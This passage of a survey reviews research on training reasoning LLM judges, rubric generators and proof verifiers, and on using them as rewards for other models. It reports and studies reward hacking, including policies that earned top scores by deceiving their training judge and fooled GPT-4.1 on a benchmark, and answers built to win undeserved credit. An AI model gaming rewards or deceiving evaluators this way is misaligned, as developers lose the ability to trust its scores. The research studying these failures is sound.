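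The measurement is also open to doubt, because Zhang and colleagues identified the form of a judgement from signs such as the number of principles and certain trigger phrases. In their examples, deep judgements include the stock statement that the item needs deep reasoning. A judge could learn to write that statement on mathematics problems without solving them any better, although the gains in accuracy suggest that it learned more than that.

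A fairer test of spontaneous choice would pair forms with tasks at random during the warm-up. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran such an experiment on arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The numbers run from 0 to 10 and wrap around, so 9 + 3 gives 1, and arbitrary symbols replace the digits. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and applies a series of steps. In an inversion problem, it is given the steps and the result and must find the starting number.

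The model can work forwards or backwards on either kind of problem, but each direction is much easier on one of them. Suppose an unknown number plus 3, plus 1, gives 3. Working backwards takes two subtractions: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 wraps around to 10. Working forwards means building an equation and solving it, which becomes far more error-prone when the problem has many steps that include multiplication.

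Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on both directions, choosing a direction at random for each problem, and two others on a single direction each. They then applied GRPO on longer problems, rewarding correct answers.

| Directions in the warm-up | Evaluation before | Evaluation after | Inversion before | Inversion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
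| Backwards only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both, at random | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model whose warm-up included both directions learned within about 40 steps to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. When nine tenths of the training problems were evaluation problems, about nine tenths of its solutions ran forwards, so it was not using the more common direction for every problem. The other two models never learned the direction missing from their warm-up.

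So a reward for correct answers can teach a model to match its method to the problem, provided the model already knows both methods. But the gap between the right and wrong direction in the arithmetic experiment was very large, while the gap between breadth and depth is a few points. Mix-GRM was first taught which form to use, and later training strengthened that choice. A judge might have learned the same pairing after a random warm-up, but from a much weaker signal than in the arithmetic experiment.

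The judges trained on a single form only partly fit the arithmetic results. The broad judge gained 1.6 points on correctness from reinforcement learning, which is expected if it never learned to solve problems first. But the deep judge gained 5.2 points on preference, more than any other judge. Either it picked up some breadth, or a narrow comparison is good enough for most preference tasks once the judge has learned which principle to choose.

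### Branch-and-Rethink: a few criteria and a second look

An earlier design started from the second possibility. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced Branch-and-Rethink, a judge developed at Nvidia and the University of Illinois, in *Think Twice* that October. They argue that a judge that considers everything at once doesn't examine anything closely, a problem they call judgment diffusion.

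Their judge works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three criteria from a fixed list of eight and notes serious problems in each answer on those criteria. The list covers factual accuracy, computational precision, logical reasoning, working code, safety, completeness, following instructions and clarity. In the second turn, the judge re-examines the answers using its notes and gives a verdict. The prompt for this turn puts correctness before method and method before presentation for factual and technical questions, and puts the user's intent first for creative requests. None of the eight criteria concerns tone, so the judge would have to consider tact in a letter of condolence as part of the user's intent.

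Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by GRPO, without a warm-up on example judgements. The reward was 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output in the wrong format, and both turns received it. The large penalty makes the judge learn the format first. Suppose that of eight judgements, four are correct, three are wrong and one is malformed. The mean reward is −16.25 and the standard deviation about 32, which gives advantages of

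$$\text{correct: } 0.51 \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.20 \qquad \text{malformed: } -2.62$$

Even the wrong verdicts have a positive advantage in this group. They lose it once every judgement follows the format.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
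| RRM, 32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |

The smaller Branch-and-Rethink judge beat judges four times its size on average, though part of its lead may come from its newer Qwen3 base, since those judges were built on Qwen2.5. On RM-Bench, the 14-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink judge beat RRM-32B by 4.8 points on code, 3.6 on chat and 0.7 on mathematics, but trailed it by 1.6 on safety.

On the same benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink judge also outscored Mix-GRM, by 11.6 points on mathematics, 10.4 on code and 3.7 on chat. Branch-and-Rethink could generate up to 8,192 tokens and trained for four times as many steps, while Mix-GRM's judgements averaged 731 tokens. Because the judges differ in several ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, but it gives little support to the idea that a judgement's form matters more than its length.

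### What the two turns contribute

Jiao and colleagues trained versions of the same judges with parts removed, to separate the effect of the design from that of the starting model. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

| Version | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two turns, but no choice of criteria | 81.3 | 82.5 |
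| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| No penalty for the wrong format | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Without the Skywork training data | 80.3 | 82.0 |

A judge that chose criteria and reached its verdict in one turn did slightly better than a judge that took two turns without choosing criteria. Choosing criteria therefore seems to matter at least as much as taking a second turn. With the larger model, accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three and four. Leaving out Skywork, a preference dataset and the only source of safety examples, hurt performance about as much as leaving out the second turn.

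Jiao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to assign each sentence of a judgement to a criterion, to see how much text each criterion received. On code, about a quarter of RRM-32B's tokens were about whether the program worked, while more than three quarters of Branch-and-Rethink's were about that or computational precision. Some of this concentration comes directly from Branch-and-Rethink's prompt, which tells the judge to discuss only the criteria it chose.

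A judge can focus on the right criterion and still miss the error. In the paper's example, two C++ programs from RM-Bench are supposed to return the numbers that contain no even digit. The judge chose working code as one of its criteria, found no fault in either program, and preferred the first because the second had its main function commented out. One answer in each RM-Bench pair is wrong, so the judge probably missed a bug and based its decision on presentation.

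Jiao and colleagues report that, without a format penalty, the judge learned to write minimal text and skip the intended reasoning before giving a verdict. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.9 at 14 billion, which raises a more basic doubt about how much that reasoning contributes to accuracy.

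## DeepSeekMath-V2 and ReVeR: written rubrics and checked judgements

A reward that depends only on the verdict does little to make a judge's critique careful, or even true. Two other systems supervise more than the verdict, and both set their grading principles before judging begins. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a DeepSeek judge that grades mathematical proofs against a fixed rubric, and a second model that checks whether the faults the judge identifies are real. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) introduces ReVeR, which writes a rubric before it sees any answer and then runs small programs to test answers against that rubric.

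### Grading a proof

No program can check whether a proof in ordinary language is valid, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training. The rubric in DeepSeekMath-V2 gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap. A proof that cites a published result must also prove that result.

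Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, used a DeepSeek model to write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the judge with GRPO, starting from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning about mathematics and code. The judge reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the reward is

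$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where the format term is 1 if the output contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise.

A judgement can earn this reward in full for the wrong reason. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because its seventh step divides by a quantity that may be zero. A judgement that misses this error but wrongly calls the third step false, and so also gives 0, earns the full reward. GRPO then makes all of its text more likely, including the false claim about the third step. With only three possible scores, matching the experts' score by chance is common, and a judge that always answers 0.5 never earns less than half the reward. The problem arises only with flawed proofs, because a judge that correctly gives a sound proof 1 doesn't need to invent a fault.

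### The second check

To close the gap, mathematicians also scored the quality of the judge's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores from the problem, the proof and the analysis. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it names is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes the proof inaccurately or gives the proof a score that does not match the faults.

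An analysis that finds no fault passes this check even when the proof contains an obvious error. The meta-verifier therefore looks only for false accusations, and the comparison with the experts' score has to catch the missed faults. The full reward multiplies the parts:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms of the reward are multiplied, a correct score cannot make up for an invented fault. The table shows four hypothetical judgements of the proof that divides by zero, with their GRPO advantages under each reward.

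| Judgement | Score reward | Meta score | Advantage, score only | Advantage, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the division by zero, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.51 |
| Invents a fault in step 3, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.90 |
| Finds the division and invents a fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Finds no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 | −0.90 |

Without the check, GRPO reinforces a judgement that cites an invented fault as strongly as one that cites the real fault. The check lowers the reward for citing an invented fault so that it is no higher than the reward for missing the error.

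On held-out proofs, the second check raised the average quality rating of the judge's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. A benchmark that records only those scores would have shown no improvement. But the meta-verifier gave the quality ratings and also supplied the reward, so the judge may have learned partly to satisfy it. Having the mathematicians rate both sets of analyses would show how much of the rise is real.

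A separate experiment did find a gain in verdict accuracy. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter judge on university-level proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also covered its reasons. The model that checked the reasons had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it compared the judge's analysis with an expert's. The table shows verdict accuracy on 94 held-out proofs. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

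| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Training on verdicts made the judge reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. Rewarding its reasons as well raised the rejection of invalid proofs by another 4.8 points without increasing the rejection of valid ones, but this difference amounts to at most four or five proofs, so it is only suggestive. There is stronger evidence that the reasons need checking. Across eleven general models, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 points when a rejection also needed correct reasons to count.

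### One confirmed fault against a majority

A second check also makes it safer for a developer to act on a fault reported by only one of several analyses. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error. If eight analyses are independent, at least one finds it 83% of the time, but a majority does so only 1% of the time. However, if each analysis of a sound proof reports a nonexistent fault 5% of the time, at least one of eight will do so 34% of the time. Checking each reported fault removes much of the risk of rejecting a sound proof, and Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a fault is easier than finding one.

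DeepSeekMath-V2 used the judge and meta-verifier to label new proofs without experts. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to an expert or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements.

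*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives results for a similar method, OSVerify, in which one component proposes errors and a validator decides whether they are real. The table shows how many flawed proofs each method caught while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model chosen because it is fairly weak.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
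|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify, validator trained with GRPO | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Making accusations and confirming them in separate steps scored 15 to 32 points higher than voting on all three sets. Training the validator helped a lot on Putnam100 but hardly at all on the other two sets. FirstProof-Eval is the cleanest test of that training because its problems were not in the training data, and the gain there was two or three of 59 flawed proofs.

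Kong and colleagues tried the riskier rule of rejecting a proof if any of eight judgements rejected it. With a better-trained version of their judge, this raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance of valid ones only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight judgements had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted just 19% of the valid proofs. The judge evidently tends to reach the same verdict each time it checks a given proof, as DeepSeek-GRM did. This made the strict rule safe here, but it also limits how many new errors extra judgements can find.

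### ReVeR: a rubric from the task alone

A fixed rubric suits proofs because every proof has to meet the same standard. Other tasks need their own rubrics, and a common way to write them is to compare answers. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a large model compare the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and turn the differences into a short rubric. They then trained a rubric generator on 3,000 such examples. Using its rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 86.1% on RM-Bench without any training as a judge.

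Liu and Wang object that such a rubric depends on which answers were available. If both answers ignore a requirement, comparing them will not reveal it. ReVeR's generator therefore reads only the task. It works out what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how an answer could fail while looking relevant. It then writes roughly five rubric items of two types. Hard rules are explicit requirements that an answer either meets or breaks, and graded principles are qualities scored from 0 to 100. For a letter of condolence, "under 150 words" would be a hard rule and "the tone suits a colleague" a graded principle.

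The judge then scores each answer separately. It can run up to three short Python programs per answer, for instance to count words or look for a forbidden term, and it judges the remaining items by reading. If an answer meets *h* hard rules and its scores on the graded principles average *p*, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{p}{101}$$

The second part is always below 1, so graded principles matter only between answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

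In one example, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Answer A contains 16 p's and answer B contains 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and scored A 3.10 and B 2.00. Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter judge without tools, wrote the same rule about the letter p but preferred B every time, once on the grounds that only B had enough p's. A more carefully written rubric would not have prevented that mistake. ReVeR's first hard rule was that the answer must name a college. Neither answer does, and a comparison of the two would have missed this.

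### The generator's reward

The generator and the judge are separate 4-billion-parameter models. Both first learned by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote rubrics and judgements without seeing the preference labels. Liu and Wang used the labels only afterwards, to discard examples in which the larger model had not scored the preferred answer higher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore had no known verdict to justify, unlike the model that corrected RM-R1's warm-up examples.

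The generator then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO on 7,118 preference pairs, while the judge stayed fixed. Let *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ be the judge's totals for the preferred and the rejected answer under a rubric. The rubric's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rubric and both judgements are valid and } S^{+} > S^{-}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a tie earns nothing. The table shows accuracy on eleven benchmark sets, averaged separately for the four about following precise instructions and the other seven, which cover chat, knowledge and reasoning.

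| Judge | Instructions | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 53.0 | 59.2 | 57.0 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 66.9 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR, with reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 57.3 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| RRM, 32B | 50.4 | 74.7 | 65.8 |

ReVeR's lead over the much larger reasoning judges comes entirely from instruction following, where many requirements can be checked by counting. It trails them by four to six points on the other sets. Python access alone does not explain the lead, because the untrained model also had it and scored 53.0.

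Imitation produced 11.1 of the 12.1 points gained. In a single training run, reinforcement learning added 2.2 points on instructions and 0.3 elsewhere. It also shortened the reasoning before the rubric by more than half. GRPO had shortened Think-RM's traces too, and in both cases rewarding the outcome did not appear to encourage long reasoning.

### Telling answers apart and being faithful to the task

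Accuracy rose slightly, but the rubrics agreed less with those that experts had written for the same tasks. Liu and Wang measured this agreement on 542 prompts from RubricBench, using a score that combines how many of the experts' items a rubric covers with how many of its own items the experts also listed.

| | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
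| Agreement with experts | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of hard rules | 48.2 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Pairs left tied | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 52.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 |

The reward explains the shift, because a rubric without graded principles gets no reward when two answers tie by meeting the same number of hard rules. Adding a graded principle breaks nearly every such tie. Even if the judge scored it at random from 0 to 100, the preferred answer would score higher 49.5% of the time. A vague principle therefore raises the expected reward, without lowering it on pairs that the hard rules already settle.

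The new items were often of this kind. The word "accurately" appeared in 1.9% of chat items before reinforcement learning and 7.2% after it, while requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish disappeared. After training, graded principles gave the right verdict on only 49.5% of the chat pairs and 46.5% of the instruction pairs they decided, no better than guessing. The figures for hard rules were 58.5% and 77.1%.

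Strict matching may explain part of the fall in agreement. For the prompt "how to drink water", the trained generator included practical steps such as posture and breath control, but the matching model did not match these to the experts' item about specific practical details. But the shift away from hard rules does not depend on the matching.

Liu and Wang conclude that telling two answers apart and stating what the task requires are different abilities, and that preference benchmarks measure only the first. ReVeR's reinforcement learning has the same flaw as the training of DeepSeek's first proof judge, but at an earlier step, when the rubric is written. A rubric, like a critique, can earn full reward for the wrong reasons because the reward doesn't depend on comparing it with the task. The programs make individual verdicts more reliable, but they cannot add a requirement that the rubric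 leaves out.

### Training on every criterion

A more direct way to supervise a judgement is to label each of its parts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images. Several frontier models propose a rubric for each question, and another step merges their proposals. If a rubric item has a definite value, such as a time of 18:15, the judge only copies the value stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the target. For other items, the judge compares the answer with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

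Several frontier models scored each answer on every item, and the median score became the label for training the judge. The 18,251 training examples contain 58,224 items, about three per answer. The judge received its average reward across the items, plus a reward for valid format. It therefore gets partial credit for judging two of three items correctly, whereas a pairwise verdict earns all or nothing. The judge's free-form reasoning does not affect the reward.

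| Training | Values copied correctly | Credit on other items | All items | Answers with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Imitation | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Imitation alone was enough for most of the improvement. The untrained judge often chose the wrong procedure for an item, and either kind of training fixed this. Across all items, reinforcement learning scored 0.7 points higher than imitation, which is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) used only imitation, training an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate how a 32-billion-parameter judge marks items as met or not met.

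Hiding information from the judge mattered more than these averages suggest. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers, some of them designed to win credit without giving the solution. When the judge could see the target values and the image, its accuracy on ordinary answers fell only from 95.0% to 94.6%. But undeserved credit rose from 18.0% to 22.4% on the deliberately deceptive answers, and from 11.5% to 15.7% on answers that never stated a conclusion. A reference answer greatly helped DeepSeek-GRM decide which answer was right, but a judge that only has to report what an answer says may copy from the reference instead.

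### What preference labels leave out

An ordinary preference label doesn't include a reason for the preference. DeepSeek's method needs experts to grade individual proofs and then criticisms of those proofs, at least until automatic labelling is good enough to replace them. Kong and colleagues needed even more detail. Their experts produced about 2,000 annotations, analysing each proof to the end and separating fatal errors from repairable ones, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. For everyday requests, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the verdict reward by how well the judge's reasons matched those of human annotators, which requires annotators to write their reasons down.

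ReVeR needs no new human labels for training, but it needs a strong model to imitate and tasks whose requirements are clear from the request. Its filter discarded 27% of the preference pairs, mostly because the larger model preferred the answer labelled worse. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may reflect tastes that differ from the larger model's, and a judge of condolence letters would have the most to learn from those pairs.

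Yu's method replaces human labels with reference answers and the median of several models' grades. The median filters out a mistake made by one model but not one made by most of them, and the reported accuracy of 95.0% measures agreement with those models' grades. Yu and colleagues also note that the rubrics come from outside the training loop and do not improve during training, so a requirement left out of a rubric is never added, even if the judge learns to grade the rest well.

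## Reasoning judges used to train other models

RewardBench, PPE and similar benchmarks test a judge on a fixed collection of answers. In reinforcement learning, the answers change during training because whatever the judge overrates gets a high reward and becomes more common. Hong and colleagues found that Think-RM gave more accurate verdicts than short judges, but the policy trained with it was no better than theirs once AlpacaEval corrected for length. Benchmark accuracy therefore may not predict how well a judge works for training.

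Pan and colleagues trace the problem to the number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V* to the power *H* outputs of length *H*, and a reward model learns from a tiny fraction of them. As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

A benchmark can miss a weakness in a judge. Suppose the judge gives top marks to a kind of worthless answer that an untrained policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 738 answers has only a 7% chance of containing one. A training run that samples 1,024 answers per step would produce about a hundred in its first thousand steps even if they never became more frequent, and GRPO would start reinforcing them as soon as the first one appeared.

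### A model in place of human preferences

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale University tested judges by using them to train other models. Their paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, replaces human preferences with the scores of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This reference judge labelled the training data for smaller judges and evaluated the policies trained with those judges. The design follows 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on what happens when a policy optimises a reward model too hard.

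The reference judge read an instruction and an answer, reasoned at its highest effort setting, and scored the answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers collected about 164,000 such scores for answers from Tulu 3, an open collection of preference data. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning traces and scores, and were then trained with GRPO. Because of the cost, the researchers did not train reasoning judges larger than 8 billion parameters.

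In the GRPO stage, a judgement without a valid score received −1. Otherwise, for a predicted score *s*′ and a reference score *s*, the reward was

$$r = \frac{81 - (s' - s)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score that is off by one point still earns 0.988. Suppose that of eight judgements, three match the reference score exactly, four are off by one and one has no valid score. Their advantages are

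$$\text{exact: } 0.39 \qquad \text{off by one: } 0.37 \qquad \text{invalid: } -2.65$$

so GRPO hardly distinguishes an exact score from a near miss while invalid outputs remain common. Before this stage, 5% to 10% of judgements were malformed, which puts at least one in about 34% to 57% of all groups of eight. The researchers found that GRPO mainly improved the format and brought the malformed share below 1%. Most of what the reasoning judges knew about judging therefore came from imitation.

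Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, rather than a single sampled score. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a reward of 7.4. This averaging avoids most of the ties that weaken pointwise judges. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. The reasoning judges ran on 32 Nvidia A100 chips, as many as the researchers used to train the policy.

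### Similar judges, different policies

The researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference on 738 held-out examples, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Let *D*ₒ be the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and *D*ₑ the average squared difference between scores paired at random. Then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

and the paper multiplies the result by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

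Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models agreed more closely with the reference when they reasoned, except the smallest model, because it often skipped its reasoning even in reasoning mode. Fine-tuning greatly raised agreement and left a much smaller gap between judges with and without reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8, ahead of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. A developer choosing by this test would have picked the larger judge, which also runs faster per judgement because it writes only a score.

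The two kinds of judge differed greatly when used to train policies. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards from their own judge, in most cases up to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge peaked and then fell. This is the reward hacking that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but all these policies ended in severe reward hacking. The researchers also penalised the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point, but saw the same decline at every weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

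Policies trained by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge gave only partial protection. Its policies still declined after peaking, though they peaked higher and declined less severely than those of its non-reasoning counterpart.

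On these scores alone, the experiment is a clear success for reasoning judges, and it would suggest that long reasoning matters more for training than benchmarks indicate.

### High scores through deception

The outputs contradict that conclusion. The researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it used the same strategy throughout, earning its scores by deceiving the judge instead of answering well. The sudden rise in scores late in training probably came when policies discovered strategies like this. It is unknown whether the slower gains before then were real improvements, because nobody asked people to rate the earlier outputs.

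After preliminary experiments, the researchers had already instructed the reference judge to treat answers written to manipulate the score as very poor. They rewrote the instructions several times to target the deception directly, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. The researchers used it to score answers on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard, mostly technical prompts. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, so the test differed from the training in its judge, format and requests. The table shows scores after the benchmark's correction for style. The pairwise judge in the second row is from a later experiment.

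| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model should arouse suspicion if it matches o3 and scores more than twice as high at creative writing as a Llama model almost nine times its size. But a developer who trained a larger policy might see a smaller, believable gain and never investigate. The benchmark's style correction did not expose the deception. It lowered the hard-prompt score of the policy trained by the pairwise judge from 97.2 to 86.2, which is still close to the top of the ranking.

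There are limits to how widely the deception transferred. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard-V2. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other standard judge, but the researchers preferred GPT-4.1 because it is easier to specify an exact version of it.

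### What made the reasoning judges different

Further experiments varied the judge's training, inputs and reasoning length. The last column of the table describes how the reference judge scored the policies, though high scores may reflect deception.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Decline |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Decline |
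| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Decline |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Decline |
| 8B, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Decline |
| 8B, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Intermediate on average |
| 4B, high effort | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | High scores |

The two 8-billion-parameter judges at 86.0 have the same printed value, 85.99, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

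Agreement explains little of this pattern. The rubric judge, which did not reason, had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies it trained still deteriorated, so good rubrics did not make up for the missing reasoning. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for every instruction, and the judge received it both while learning to score and while training the policy. Rubrics raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter model from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but added only 1.9 points after it. The experiment did not test rubrics with a reasoning judge, the combination RM-R1 and ReVeR use.

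Reasoning was not enough by itself either. Judges trained by GRPO alone, without the reference judge's traces, wrote reasoning before their scores and had almost the same agreement at 4 billion parameters, 85.1 compared with 85.9. But the policies trained with them earned high rewards in training and low scores from the reference judge. When Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, its scores for the policy also rose quickly, while the reference judge's scores improved little. These results are relevant to judges such as J1, which learned from verdicts without example traces, although J1's training data and starting models were different.

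More reasoning effort helped, but the effect of length is hard to isolate. The researchers produced the shorter judges by running gpt-oss-120b at lower settings and training Qwen3-8B to imitate the results. They kept only examples on which the lower setting gave the same score as the high one, which left 125,000 examples for low effort. The 4-billion-parameter judge at high effort and the 8-billion-parameter judge at medium effort agreed with the reference equally well, but policies trained with the smaller judge scored higher. This suggests that longer reasoning helps, although the high-effort judges had imitated the same mode of gpt-oss-120b that later evaluated the policies, so their advantage may come partly from resembling the evaluator more closely.

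The same concern applies to the whole result. A judge that learns only scores probably has its own weaknesses, and exploiting them doesn't help a policy score well with the reference judge. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also inherit its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them would score well with both. On this reading, the reasoning judges were closer copies of the reference judge but not necessarily better judges, which fits the failure of judges trained without reasoning traces. The researchers conclude, more favourably, that supervising the process of judging can be critical. Both readings can be true, since imitating the reference judge's reasoning is useful to the extent that the reference judge is sound.

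The pairwise experiment gave the same result. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judge predicted the reference judge's choice between two answers 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. To train Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers rewarded each answer with its win rate against the other seven in its group. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge deteriorated, while the one trained with the reasoning judge scored highly, again by deception. Comparing answers in pairs made training take about six times as long on the same chips, so the researchers did not repeat the experiment at a larger scale.

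### What a reference judge can and cannot show

A synthetic reference judge allows experiments that would be impractical with people. It can score every checkpoint of every policy by one standard, and all the judges learn from the same labels. It also helps expose failure, because when the training judge's scores rise and the reference judge's fall, the policy has exploited something that the reference judge does not reward.

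Agreement between the two is much weaker evidence of success, because both may be wrong together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check when training with rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the same answers to requests unlike those in training. The method tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger model rejects. Using a different family makes shared weaknesses less likely, but the paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

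Criteria from human experts provide a more independent test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on rubrics made medical answers cover more of the rubric but score lower on physicians' criteria kept out of training. The size of both changes depended on the grading model. The paper's remedy is to merge each rubric's 20 to 30 narrow items into two to five broader dimensions, so that a policy gains less by satisfying items one at a time.

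Human preferences are also much harder to predict than a model's, which matters for the Meta and Yale result. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge matched the reference judge's choices 94.8% of the time, whereas the larger J1 judges matched the human votes in PPE only about two thirds of the time. The pairs were different, but a single model applying one set of rules is bound to be more consistent than thousands of website visitors.

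Human votes do not come with thousand-token reasoning traces, which separated the successful judges from the rest. The closest substitute is written reasons, such as those in HelpSteer2-Preference, but these are far shorter. A developer could have a strong model write the traces instead, but the judge might then copy that model's weaknesses.

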